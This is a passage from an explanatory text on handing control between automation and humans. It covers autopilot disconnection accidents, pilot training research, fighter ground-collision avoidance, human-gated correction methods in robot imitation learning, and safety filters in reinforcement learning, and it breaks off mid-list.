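The crew had extended the flaps, which lowered the wings' angle of attack. When they retracted the flaps during a descent, the autopilot raised the nose to maintain the chosen rate of descent. As the angle of attack passed 5 degrees, the air separated from the wing near the right aileron. The airflow then pulled the aileron away from its neutral position instead of pushing it back, an effect called a hinge moment reversal. *Avions de Transport Regional 72-212*, a review by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, records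 that the ailerons started to move and, about half a second later, swung almost to their limit as the autopilot disconnected.

The aircraft rolled 77 degrees to the right and had started to level out when the rising nose brought the angle of attack above 5 degrees again and the ailerons swung over as before. Pulling up is a natural response to a dive, but here it brought back the fault that had caused the dive. The aircraft hit a field less than half a minute after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 68 people on board.

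The NTSB (2022), in findings it last revised in 2002, concluded that the crew had acted in line with their training. They knew there was ice on the aircraft, but nobody had told them that ice could suddenly disconnect the autopilot and move the ailerons. Holding the wings level would have taken 60 pounds of force on the wheel. Both pilots were qualified flying instructors, but they had probably never experienced such extreme attitudes in an ATR 72. The NTSB thought training in unusual attitudes might have helped, but the investigation also found that standard recovery techniques might not have worked for pilots who did not know that ice could move the ailerons.

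France's accident investigation agency, the BEA (2022), blamed the crew for staying in known icing conditions against company policy, but acknowledged that the manufacturer, the regulators and the investigators had not anticipated the reversal either. Leaving earlier would probably have prevented the accident, but the decision to stay does not explain why the pilots could not recover.

The autopilot's role in hiding the problem is less clear than in the China Airlines case. The FAA later banned autopilot use in severe icing because it may prevent pilots from feeling changes in the aircraft's handling. A pilot flying by hand might have noticed such changes earlier, but the reversal came with almost no warning.

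### Air France 447

In the third accident, an Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at night when ice crystals probably blocked its airspeed probes. The readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot, which had not been compensating for a growing fault, disconnected. The flight-control software then switched to a mode without its usual protection against stalling. An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack becomes so large that the wings lose much of their lift.

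The aircraft was still cruising normally at this point. According to the BEA's final report, the speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds. The co-pilot who was flying raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed steeply and lost speed. Forty-six seconds after the disconnection, the stall warning began to sound continuously, and he kept pulling the nose up. The angle of attack later exceeded 40 degrees. The aircraft fell into the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

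The pilots therefore created most of the unfamiliar state after they took over. But flying by hand at that altitude was also unfamiliar, and Occupational Health & Safety's *AF 447 Final Report Highlights Pilots' Training* (2012) notes that the co-pilots had no training in it. The speed margins were also small, with the upper limit on the speed display only about 10 knots above cruising speed and the recommended minimum about 30 knots below it. FlightGlobal quotes the investigators as attributing the excessive first control movements to startle and emotional shock when the autopilot disconnected.

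The crew recognised that they had lost the speed readings but did not connect this with the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Under that procedure, they should have switched off the flight director, a pair of guidance bars on the display that show where to point the nose. They left it on, and at times the bars indicated that they should raise the nose. The stall warning also became misleading. It stopped when the measured speeds became invalid, then restarted when the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose and the readings became valid again.

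The captain had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in the simulator during his most recent training seasons, but he was resting when the autopilot disconnected. He returned 97 seconds later, when the aircraft was still near its cruising altitude but falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. The BEA considered the situation very difficult to diagnose for someone who had not seen what came before. He would have had to ask the co-pilots, and the situation was too urgent for that.

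### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why such takeovers are difficult in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay mainly about operators of industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. The operator has to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

People are poor at watching for rare events over long periods. Taking over also requires skills that need practice, and the automation now does the work that used to provide that practice. Because the automation handles the ordinary cases, operators mostly take over in abnormal ones, so they need more skill than before even though they get less practice.

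Bainbridge distinguished manual skill from knowledge. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and someone who has only been monitoring a process needs time to build the up-to-date picture that someone who has been controlling it already has. She also warned that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it, and recommended that automation fail obviously. Her final irony was that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

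Experiments can test whether skills fade and how fast. Gawron's *Automation in Aviation* (2019) lists questions that Wiener and Curry raised in 1980, including how quickly manual skills deteriorate, how much practice prevents this, and whether people need a warm-up period when they change from monitoring to controlling.

We cannot answer these questions from the accidents alone. Lack of recent practice may have contributed to the China Airlines and Air France accidents. The American Eagle crew, however, faced a fault that nobody had taught them about, and more hours of ordinary manual flying would not have given them that knowledge.

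### Which skills fade

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had sixteen airline pilots fly routine and non-routine scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The researchers varied how much automation the pilots could use, graded their flying and asked them what they were thinking about during the flight.

The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that accompanies manual flying, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising instrument failures. Pilots who let their minds wander while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

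This supports Bainbridge's argument about knowledge and attention more than her argument about manual skill. It also fits the China Airlines accident, in which the captain overlooked the bank before he made any mistake with the controls. However, the sixteen volunteers knew that researchers were grading them, so they may have been more alert than a crew on a long night flight. The scenarios didn't require them to recover from the extreme attitudes in the accidents, so the study can't show whether skills for those situations last.

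### What surprise does to a practised response

In the accidents, the pilots were surprised and in an unfamiliar state at the same time. To measure the effect of surprise alone, researchers need to give pilots the same event with and without warning.

In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 airline pilots on three events that regular training covers: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure during take-off. Each pilot faced every event both as it is presented in training and in less predictable circumstances. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike to the familiar versions, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the events came unexpectedly. The researchers concluded that pilots had practised carrying out responses more than recognising when they were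 needed.

Landman, Groen and colleagues found a similar effect in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017). Twenty pilots recovered from a stall in a moving simulator, both when they expected it and when they did not. They had more difficulty following the recommended recovery steps when the stall surprised them. The pilots had the same skills in both conditions, so the surprise caused the drop in performance.

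A training scenario can therefore include the right aircraft state and still leave out an important part of the takeover. If the instructor announces the stall, the pilot does not have to work out what is wrong while flying the aircraft, as they would after a real disconnection. Similarly, in imitation learning, a recording of an expert's recovery shows which actions to take but not how the expert recognised the problem.

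### Training for upsets and surprises

*Human factors approaches and models in LOC-I accident analysis and prevention* (Sikora, Hari and Hanusch, 2020) describes upset prevention and recovery training as an industry standard. The training teaches pilots to avoid and recover from extreme attitudes and stalls, and includes simulator exercises and teamwork training. Since 2019, US airlines have had to provide simulator training in full stalls, upsets and unreliable airspeed, which covers some of what the crews in these accidents lacked.

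The need for such training is clear. In an airline industry analysis of accidents in 2017, loss of control in flight accounted for 9 percent of the accidents but 58 percent of the deaths. Most loss-of-control situations develop in under 10 seconds. The evidence that the training reduces accidents is much weaker. Sikora and colleagues support teamwork training by citing three incidents, including a Qantas flight whose crew landed safely after an engine broke apart. Three selected cases cannot separate the effect of training from differences in aircraft, failures and crews.

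In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues tested whether varied, unpredictable practice better prepares pilots for surprises. Two small groups practised dealing with control problems in a simulator. One group practised with predictable problems, while the other faced varied problems without knowing what to expect. When both groups later faced a new problem by surprise, the second group applied their training better. This is direct evidence for varying the scenarios, although it comes from a simulator and does not show how long the benefit lasts.

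Training also has to include the right facts. An ATR 72 pilot who had practised many kinds of upset could still have made the reversal return by pulling up. After the accident, the FAA issued directives describing what severe icing looks like, restricting the use of flaps and instructing crews to hold the control wheel firmly when disconnecting the autopilot.

### Warning the pilots before the autopilot disconnects

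US rules required a light and a sound after the autopilot switched off. Eric Geiselman and three colleagues, with backgrounds as pilots, instructors and human factors researchers, argued that the warning should come before the autopilot disconnected. *Redesign for sudden autopilot disconnection needed, say flight safety experts* (2013), a summary of their work, compares a sudden disconnection to a pilot throwing up both hands and telling the other pilot to take over.

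The benefit of an advance warning depends on how the problem develops. If an alert had sounded when the China Airlines autopilot reached its limit, the wings would still have been almost level, and the crew would have had 67 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot. On the American Eagle flight, the autopilot disconnected only about half a second after the ailerons first moved, so a useful warning would have had to detect the ice or the disturbed airflow earlier. On the Air France flight, the autopilot disconnected because its speed data had become unreliable, and any advance warning would probably have been very short.

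An alert based on how much correction the autopilot is applying would be simple to build, because the system already has that data. The alert could sound too often in turbulence, when large corrections are normal. Requiring the correction to stay large for several seconds would reduce false alarms but give less warning of a fast-growing fault. Geiselman and colleagues offered prototypes they considered affordable, but a prototype does not show how much such warnings would improve takeovers.

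### Confirming who has control

When one pilot hands control to the other, the receiving pilot confirms it aloud. Geiselman and colleagues recommended that autopilots follow the same protocol. This might have prevented a misunderstanding in a case investigated by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2016). A cargo aircraft was approaching Guernsey at night in a strong crosswind when its autopilot disengaged about 220 feet above the airfield. Neither pilot heard the one-second alert that should have followed. The co-pilot repeatedly pressed the disconnect switch and felt that the controls were stiff, "as if the autopilot was in".

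The crew abandoned the landing and did not realise the autopilot was off until they had levelled out at 2,000 feet. The investigators found no technical defect that would have caused the incident. They could not determine whether the alert had sounded, because later activity on the ground had overwritten the cockpit recording. The main displays indicated the disconnection by removing a small label, a change that is easy to miss during a difficult landing.

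The opposite mistake can be worse. In a 1972 accident that Gawron lists, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet were busy with a landing gear problem when a light push on the control wheel switched off the autopilot's altitude hold. They didn't hear the altitude alert, and the aircraft crashed. In 1994, a China Airlines crew at Nagoya pushed the nose down while the autopilot, still set to abandon the landing, trimmed it back up. The aircraft stalled and crashed.

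Pilots who have confirmed which of them has control may still misunderstand what the aircraft is doing. On Air France 447, one co-pilot announced that he had the controls as soon as the autopilot disconnected, and then put the aircraft into a stall. Later the other co-pilot briefly took control, and the first took it back without saying so. Clearer handovers might have helped, but neither had recognised the stall.

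An autopilot can wait for confirmation only if it can still fly safely in the meantime. If it has lost its airspeed data, it may need to disengage at once or switch to a simpler mode that does not use that data.

### Taking control to avoid the ground

The automatic ground-collision avoidance system on American F-16 and F-35 fighters takes control from the pilot for a few seconds and then returns it. It is mainly meant to save pilots who have fainted under strong acceleration, become disoriented or focused so hard on a target that they don't notice the ground.

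The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started a recovery now, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. It takes over when the predicted recovery would clear the ground by only a set margin. This keeps the aircraft within its recoverable region, but the designers made the takeover as late as they safely could because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would be tempted to switch off a system that interfered with normal flying. The designers therefore ranked doing no harm and staying out of the pilot's way above preventing collisions.

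The recovery manoeuvre is always much the same. The aircraft rolls until its wings are level and then pulls up at about 5 g, five times the normal force of gravity. A simplified calculation shows how little time is available. If an aircraft dives at speed $v$ and angle $\theta$, takes time $t_r$ to roll level and then pulls up at $n$ times gravity, the height it loses is roughly

$$h\approx v\,t_r\sin\theta+\frac{v^2(1-\cos\theta)}{(n-1)g}.$$

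An aircraft in a 30-degree dive at 250 metres per second would lose 125 metres during a one-second roll and 213 metres during a 5 g pull-up, or about 340 metres in total. If it kept diving, it would cover that height in 2.7 seconds. A warning at that height would be of little use to a pilot who had fainted, and even an alert pilot would have to respond almost immediately.

The US Air Force began equipping F-16s with the system in 2014 and F-35s in 2019. By 2019, it had been credited with saving at least seven pilots. In a 2016 training flight, a student lost consciousness during a hard turn and his F-16 went into a steep dive. His instructor, in another aircraft, called on him to recover, and the system pulled the aircraft out of the dive. Because the student was unconscious, it is fairly certain that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. In other cases, one has to judge whether the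 pilot would have reacted in time.

The handback is easier than in the three airline accidents because the system returns control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain with its wings level, a state the pilot has flown in many times. However, it does so whether or not the pilot is ready, and someone who has just regained consciousness may not know what has happened. The system therefore keeps monitoring the flight path after the handback and can take over again if the aircraft heads back towards the ground.

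## When a person corrects a robot and hands control back

When a driver or pilot takes over, the automation usually learns nothing from it. In robot learning, the system can record what the person does and retrain the robot's policy on it, so the policy learns how to act in states that its own mistakes have produced.

DAgger collects such data by having an expert name the right action for every state the robot reaches. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) points out that this takes a lot of time, and that people find it hard to judge how a robot should move without controlling it themselves. Kelly and colleagues (2019) introduced human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), which lets a person take control whenever the robot needs correcting.

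### How human-gated correction works

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a version of HG-DAgger that runs on several robots at once. It works as follows:

1. A policy trained on human demonstrations controls the robot while an operator watches.
2. If the robot starts to go wrong, the operator takes over by remote control.
3. The system records the camera images, the robot's joint positions and every action, and marks each action as the policy's or the operator's.
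4. Once the operator has fixed the problem, the policy can resume the task.
5. The system retrains the policy on the operator's actions from successful runs and sends the new version to the robots.

This system does not train the policy on what the operator saw in roughly the last second before handing back control. The policy plans 30 actions at a time, or about one second of movement, so each training example pairs an observation with the 30 actions that followed it. The system uses an example only if the operator supplied all 30 actions. If an operator has control for 3 seconds, or 90 frames, none of the last 29 frames can begin an example, because fewer than 30 human actions remain. The policy must then continue from a state very close to those excluded observations.

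The policy may still work after the handback, because the original demonstrations often contain similar states. If it fails soon afterward, the operator takes over again and the system records a new correction. HG-DAgger can therefore learn about the states that follow a handback, but mostly from failures.

### Letting the robot request a takeover

With HG-DAgger, a person has to watch the robot constantly and guess when it can manage alone again. Other methods make the robot request help, so one person can look after several robots.

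SafeDAgger, which Zhang and Cho published in 2017, adds a second neural network to the robot's policy. This classifier predicts whether the robot's next action would differ from the person's by more than a set threshold. Zhang and Cho chose the threshold so that about 20 percent of the states in the initial data counted as unsafe. The person takes control when the classifier predicts a large difference, and the robot regains it when the classifier no longer does. Because the same threshold decides both the takeover and the handback, control can switch rapidly back and forth, which is called chattering. A single wrong prediction can also end a correction too early.

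LazyDAgger keeps SafeDAgger's rule for takeovers but changes the rule for handbacks in two ways:

- While the person has control, the system knows what the person is doing. It can therefore compare the person's action directly with the one the robot would have taken, instead of relying on the classifier.
- The difference has to fall below a second, stricter threshold before the robot regains control. This is a form of hysteresis, and it makes each correction longer.

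During training, LazyDAgger also adds small random errors to the person's actions, so the person demonstrates how to respond in a wider range of states.

### What each switch costs the supervisor

To compare such methods, Hoque and colleagues define the *supervisor burden* as

$$B=L\,C+D.$$

$C$ is the number of switches in either direction, $D$ is the number of actions the person takes, and $L$ is the time each switch takes, measured in actions. This time includes stopping other work, reaching the controls and understanding the situation.

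Suppose $L=5$ and the robot needs 20 human actions. Taking over ten times for two actions each requires 20 switches, for a burden of $5\times20+20=120$. Taking over twice for ten actions each requires only four switches, for a burden of $5\times4+20=40$. The person does the same amount of steering in a third of the time. The formula leaves out time spent watching the robot, so it would make HG-DAgger look less demanding than it is.

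Hoque and colleagues first tested LazyDAgger on three simulated walking robots, with a trained program in place of the human supervisor. LazyDAgger made 79, 56 and 46 percent fewer switches than SafeDAgger, but its corrections were longer, so its effect on the total burden depended on the time each switch took, $L$. It reduced the burden at any $L$ for one robot, but only above $L=4.3$ and $L=7.6$ for the other two. At $L=5$, it would save time on two of the three robots.

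They then had a real robot smooth a crumpled piece of fabric, align it and fold it into a triangle. The policy stayed fixed during these tests, and a person helped when the system requested it. They ran ten trials of each method.

| Method | Successful trials | Switches | Human actions | Robot actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy without help | 0 | None | None | 119 |
| SafeDAgger's rule | 2 | 53 | 34 | 108 |
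| LazyDAgger's rule | 8 | 21 | 43 | 47 |

At $L=5$, the burden would be 299 under SafeDAgger's rule and 148 under LazyDAgger's. The person took nine more actions with LazyDAgger but made 32 fewer switches.

Hysteresis cannot explain this result, because the researchers set LazyDAgger's two thresholds to the same value for the fabric task. Both methods requested takeovers in the same way, but SafeDAgger used a prediction to decide when to end one, while LazyDAgger used the person's actual behaviour. Five of SafeDAgger's eight failures were trials that reached the 15-action limit, which the researchers blame on corrections that ended too soon. Each method had only ten trials, but a gap between two and eight successes is unlikely to be luck. Evidently a poor handback rule can waste most of the benefit of having a person available.

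These methods assume that the robot can pause while it waits for help. A fabric-folding robot can do this safely, but a car on a motorway or an aircraft in flight cannot.

### Testing for unfamiliar and risky states

A robot's action can differ from the person's without causing a problem. A gripper moving through empty space can take many good paths, but a small error while it closes on an object can ruin the task. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore replaced SafeDAgger's takeover rule with two separate tests.

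One test measures *novelty*. The system trains several versions of the policy on different random samples of the human data. If these versions output very different actions in some state, that state is probably unfamiliar. The other measures *risk*, which is one minus the robot's estimated chance of completing the task from its current state. The estimate gives less weight to later success. The person takes over if either measure exceeds its threshold.

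ThriftyDAgger hands control back to the robot only when the robot's proposed action is close to the person's and the estimated risk is below a stricter threshold. It checks for agreement because its risk estimate is reliable only in familiar states. This improves on the handback conditions for the pendulum and the delivery robot, which tested only whether the state was calm. But agreement on a single action is weak evidence that a state is familiar, since a policy can propose the right action by chance.

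ThriftyDAgger sets its thresholds automatically. If the supervisor chooses to receive requests in 1 percent of steps, the takeover thresholds are the values that only 1 percent of the robot's past states exceed. The risk threshold for a handback is the median, so the robot regains control only in states that appear safer than at least half of those it has visited.

Hoque and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated task in which a robot picks up a ring and places it over a peg. The table shows how often each trained policy succeeded alone and with help available, and how many actions the person took per successful training run.

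| Method | Success alone | Success with help | Human actions in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrations only | 24 of 100 | Not tested | Not applicable |
| SafeDAgger | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 | 19.8 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 | 13.2 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 20.3 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 43.6 |

ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded most often without human help, but it learned from about twice as many human actions per run as HG-DAgger's. The amount of data doesn't fully explain its success, because a version without the novelty test used 35.1 human actions per run and succeeded only 49 times. LazyDAgger did worse than SafeDAgger when help was available, the reverse of the fabric result, so switching less often isn't enough if the system fails to request help in the states where the robot needs it.

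In a further test, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory card game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average, and the participants found 33.0 pairs of cards and took over 7.9 times. With LazyDAgger, the robots completed 5.1 tasks, and the participants found 20.9 pairs and took over 10.0 times. With HG-DAgger, the participants could not play the game at all because they had to watch the robots, yet the robots completed only 5.1 tasks.

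A policy can also be uncertain when nothing is wrong. In *MoE-DAgger* (Heo, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm pushes a cube in five phases, from approaching it to returning home. The policy has a component for each phase and continually adjusts each component's weight. When the robot moves normally from one phase to the next, the weight is split between two components, which looks much like a sign of trouble. The system therefore ignores this uncertainty for up to 1.5 seconds if the weight is shifting to the next phase. It requests help if the shift takes longer, if the split involves other phases or if the weights keep favouring an earlier phase.

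The resulting policies succeeded in 84 and 78 percent of trials on two versions of the task. Policies trained with the same amount of human control time, but with a rule that ignored the phases, succeeded in 62 and 52 percent. Each figure comes from a single round of data collection, so some of the gap could be due to which corrections the researchers happened to collect.

In this system, the person finishes the task after taking over and does not hand control back. An unnecessary takeover therefore wastes the person's time and also prevents the robot from reaching the later phases by itself, so the mistakes it would make there go unseen.

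### Going back before going forward

A person who takes over usually tries to complete the step the robot was failing at. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *RaC* that it was more useful to retreat first. They trained two robot arms to hang up a shirt, seal a container, and pack a burger into a takeaway box. The policy learned first from complete demonstrations, then from several rounds of human corrections that followed two rules.

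Under the *recovery rule*, the person moves the robot back to a familiar state and then completes the step from there. If the hanger misses the shirt's collar, for example, the person pulls the hanger back before trying again. The display marks the areas where the grippers spent the most time during the original demonstrations, to show the person where to move them.

Under the *stopping rule*, the run ends as soon as the correction is complete. The system adds only the person's actions from that run to the training data. If the policy completes a run without help, the system adds the whole run.

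The recovery rule teaches the policy to try again. Moving the hanger back is easier to learn than inserting it, because many positions are good enough to start from but only a few count as success. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the robot can always return to a good starting position. The chance that $n$ attempts all fail is then

$$(1-p)^n.$$

With $p=0.6$, the failure rate falls from 40 percent after one attempt to 6.4 percent after three. This assumes that the attempts are independent, but a policy that misjudges where the collar is may make the same mistake every time.

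After training on 5 hours of data, the policy hung the shirt successfully in 78.3 percent of 60 trials. Earlier work by another group had reached 75 percent with 5,345 demonstrations, which Hu and colleagues estimate at about 89 hours. With 60 trials, the two success rates are too close to separate, so the main difference is the amount of data. But the two groups used different robots and policies. In a fairer comparison, with ordinary demonstrations that Hu and colleagues collected on their own robot, the advantage was smaller: the new method needed at most half as much data to do as well. It also consistently outperformed HG-DAgger.

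Hu and colleagues tested both rules in a simulated assembly task. With the recovery rule, the data contained one to two frames of correction for every frame of recovery. Without it, there were three to ten frames of correction for every frame of recovery, and recoveries became scarcer in later rounds. To test the stopping rule, the researchers compared two versions of the method, both without the recovery rule. The policy improved faster with additional data when each run ended after the correction than when the robot continued.

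Policies that made more recoveries also succeeded more often. This is weaker evidence that recoveries help, because the policies came from successive rounds of training, and later policies may have improved for other reasons.

### What the stopping rule leaves untrained

Hu and colleagues end each run after a correction because any later steps would start from states that the policy and the person had produced together. A robot working alone would rarely reach such states, so correcting it there would take up human time without improving the robot much. This reasoning is sound if the robot will work alone, but if people will correct it and hand control back during everyday use, it will have to continue from those states.

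Hanging a shirt takes five steps. The third inserts the hanger into one side of the collar, and the fourth inserts it into the other. Suppose the robot drags the shirt across the table while failing at the third step, and a person then completes that step and hands back control. The robot must then attempt the fourth step with the shirt in an unusual position. Under the stopping rule, every training run with a correction at the third step ended at that step. Training therefore covered the fourth step only in full human demonstrations and in runs where the robot completed the third step without help.

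The policy could still perform well after a handback. It uses only the current camera images and the state of the arms, so the person's earlier actions can affect it only through the positions and movement of the arms and objects. It has also learned to retreat to familiar positions, which could help after a handback. The test of the stopping rule doesn't show whether the policy performs well in this situation, because it measured how well the policies performed alone.

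A team that plans to use handbacks could let some training runs continue after each correction and record how often the robot fails at the next step. For a fair comparison, the team would also need the same policy's failure rate on equally difficult scenes that it reached without help. If the robot fails more often after handbacks, the team would have a reason to collect more corrections in the states that follow them.

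### Rewinding the robot

Some failures leave a scene that even a person cannot easily correct. If a robot tips over a cup of marbles, nobody can finish pouring them into the bowl until someone gathers them up. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) therefore moves the robot back to an earlier point in the run while a person restores the objects. The person then makes the correction, and the run continues.

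The system continually measures the distance between the run so far and the most similar of the original demonstrations. If this distance exceeds a threshold, the system requests help and returns the robot to where it was when the distance was last at most a fifth of its present value. For example, if the distance is 0.50 when the system requests help, the robot goes back to where it was when the distance was last 0.10 or less. The correction then starts from a state similar to states in the demonstrations.

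Yu and colleagues tested ARMADA on four tasks, including folding a towel and hanging a mug on a holder. Over three rounds of testing, with retraining in between, the success rate rose by 25.9 percentage points on average. This was more than four times the gain from Sirius, an earlier method in which a person watches the robot throughout. The share of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points with ARMADA and 8.8 with Sirius. However, ARMADA needed more human help in the first round because of the rewinding.

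ARMADA and Sirius differ in several ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of rewinding. Yu and colleagues therefore also trained policies on data collected without rewinding, and those policies improved noticeably less.

Under RaC's recovery rule, the person drives the robot out of trouble and the policy learns to do the same. ARMADA instead rewinds the robot automatically, and the person then shows the policy how to avoid the mistake. Rewinding is useful when the robot could not undo the damage anyway, but it leaves the robot dependent on somebody who can put the objects back.

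Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026) use a simpler kind of rewinding in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*. Their system stores the robot's positions from the last 5 seconds, and the operator chooses which one to return to. They had to skip this stage of training for a task in which a robot hand rotates a marker between its fingers, because returning the fingers to an earlier position does not put the marker back where it was.

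### Making the switch smoother

The robot in this study has two hands with 20 joints each, and the operator controls them with sensor gloves. If the operator's finger positions don't match the robot's when the operator takes over, the robot's fingers jump. The mismatch also makes the training data worse, because the first movements may show the operator matching the robot's pose instead of correcting its mistake.

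To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues display both poses so that the operator can align them before taking over. The system then blends the commands over two seconds. If $q_{\text{last}}$ is the last command before the takeover, $q_{\text{operator}}$ the operator's current command and $s$ the number of seconds since the takeover, the robot receives

$$q=(1-\alpha)\,q_{\text{last}}+\alpha\,q_{\text{operator}},\qquad \alpha=\min\left(\frac{s}{2},\,1\right).$$

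Suppose the last command for a finger joint was 0.2 radians and the operator holds the same joint at 1.0. The command rises to 0.4 after half a second, 0.6 after one second and 1.0 after two. Like bumpless transfer, this gradual change prevents a jump when control switches.

For training, the system records the operator's command instead of the blended one. In the example, it would record 1.0 from the start, although the robot receives only 0.4 after half a second. The policy therefore doesn't learn to imitate the artificial delay, but the recorded images show a hand that was not yet following the recorded commands. The mismatch is small if the operator aligns the poses well beforehand.

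Zhu and colleagues started with 200 demonstrations for each of five tasks. Three of the policies succeeded in all 20 test trials after training on corrections, and the other two did so after further reinforcement learning. These results come from the whole training procedure, so they do not show how much the blending contributed. Twenty successes in a row are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14 percent.

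RaC avoids the alignment problem by using relative movements. When the operator presses a button on a hand controller, the robot's gripper starts copying the controller's movements from wherever the gripper is. Zhu and colleagues kept absolute positions so that demonstrations, corrections and the policy's own commands would all have the same meaning.

Another remedy, used in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, is to discard the first few possible training examples after every takeover, because operators may hesitate or make abrupt adjustments while they get used to the controls. But these moments also contain the states in which the robot was failing, which DAgger is meant to cover. If the system discarded the first 10 frames of the 90-frame correction described earlier, only 51 frames could begin a training example, and neither the takeover nor the handback would be among them. Heo and colleagues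 keep the entire correction instead. Their robot stops and holds its position before the person takes over, which gives the person time to prepare.

These measures all apply to the takeover. A handback can also cause a jump if the policy's first command differs from the person's last. Designers could blend the commands in the opposite direction, but for two seconds the robot would make movements that neither the policy nor the person chose.

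### Restoring a familiar scene before the handback

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Recova*, built a system that prepares the scene for a handback. It has one policy for the task and another for recovering from failures. A vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, watches the robot through four cameras and decides which policy should act:

1. The task policy runs until the task is complete or the model detects a problem.
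2. If the policy is stuck but has not disturbed the objects, a person demonstrates how to continue the task.
3. If the objects are out of place, the recovery policy receives an instruction such as "push the stuck ring down". A person takes over if this fails or if the policy has not learned a suitable recovery.
4. After a recovery by the robot, the model compares the scene with images from the start of the run. If the scene is ready, the arms return to their home position and the task policy makes a new attempt.

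When the task policy takes back control, the arms are therefore in a position well covered by its training, and the objects are in a workable arrangement. Starting with the arms in such a position also helped Li and colleagues' simulated robot. If a task needs human help twice in a row, a person demonstrates the whole next attempt. This prevents the endless cycle of takeovers and handbacks that can occur in the simplex architecture.

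Liu and colleagues tested four tasks on real robots, such as stacking rings and packing a pencil box, with 20 trials per task at each stage. The initial task policy succeeded in 23.8 percent of trials. After training on successful runs and human demonstrations collected during use, it succeeded in 77.5 percent. Adding the recovery policy raised this to 87.5 percent. The last improvement is only eight more successes in 80 trials, so its size is uncertain, but the success rate rose on all four tasks.

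People also had to take over less often. When the robot was learning to draw a mahjong tile, people took over in 7 of 8 runs in the first round and in none of 7 in the fourth. Seven runs are too few to show that the robot no longer needs help, since the true takeover rate could still be as high as 35 percent. In a later 14-minute session with four robots, people were in control 11 percent of the time.

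Returning to a home position works well for these tasks because the rings and tiles stay where they are while the arms move away. The final check also depends on what the cameras can see. A ring back in its proper place is easy to recognise, but a loose lid or a cracked object may look the same as before.

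## What a learner picks up while a safety filter overrides it

In *reinforcement learning*, the learner tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually changes its policy to collect more reward over time. It doesn't need a person to demonstrate the task, unlike robots that learn by copying human corrections. Many methods also estimate a value $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward expected after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later rewards counting for less.

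Trial and error can wreck a real robot, so designers often train with a safety filter, a second controller that takes over for single steps. The learner's experience then comes from both controllers together.

### How a filter changes the training data

A safety filter keeps dangerous states out of the training data, because the robot never gets close enough to a wall to hit it. It also adds states that the learner would not have reached alone, such as those the robot passes through while the filter is braking. The filter also leaves open whether to record the action the policy proposed or the one the robot took. If the policy proposes accelerating and the filter brakes instead, the outcome results from an action the policy didn't choose.

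*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends training value estimates on the executed action, since they would otherwise credit outcomes to actions that never happened. However, *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) points out that *on-policy* algorithms need the proposed action, because they learn from actions that the current policy chose. *Off-policy* algorithms can use either action, because they can learn from another controller's actions.

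Recording the learner's proposed action causes what *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls *action aliasing*. Suppose a car can safely accelerate by at most 1 metre per second squared. The filter turns proposals of 2, 5 and 10 into 1, so all three earn the same reward. The learner can't tell from the data that 10 is worse than 2, so its policy may settle on 10, which is harmless only while the filter is running. If the system records the executed action instead, the data contain no accelerations above 1, so the learner's estimate of the value of 10 is a guess.

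A common remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues use

$$r' = r - w\,\lVert u_{\text{proposed}}-u_{\text{executed}}\rVert^2.$$

With $w=0.1$, the three proposals cost 0.1, 1.6 and 8.1, so the learner has a reason to propose something close to 1.

### How often agents came to depend on the filter

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents to study how safety filtering, which they call "run time assurance", affects learning. One task was to keep a pendulum upright. In the other two, one in two dimensions and one in three, a spacecraft had to dock with another. It started 100 to 150 metres away and had to come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second. The filter enforced a speed limit that tightened as the craft approached,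 from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres.

The experiments used two algorithms, PPO (on-policy) and soft actor-critic, or SAC (off-policy). The four filters combined two ways of intervening with two ways of checking safety. A simplex filter switches to a backup controller at the last moment, while a *minimal-change* filter adjusts the proposed action as little as it can. An explicit filter checks states against a safe region defined in advance, while an implicit one simulates the backup controller to see whether it could still keep the system safe. The pendulum experiments used only the implicit simplex filter.

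They compared five ways of training:

- no filter
- no filter, with a penalty for breaking a safety limit
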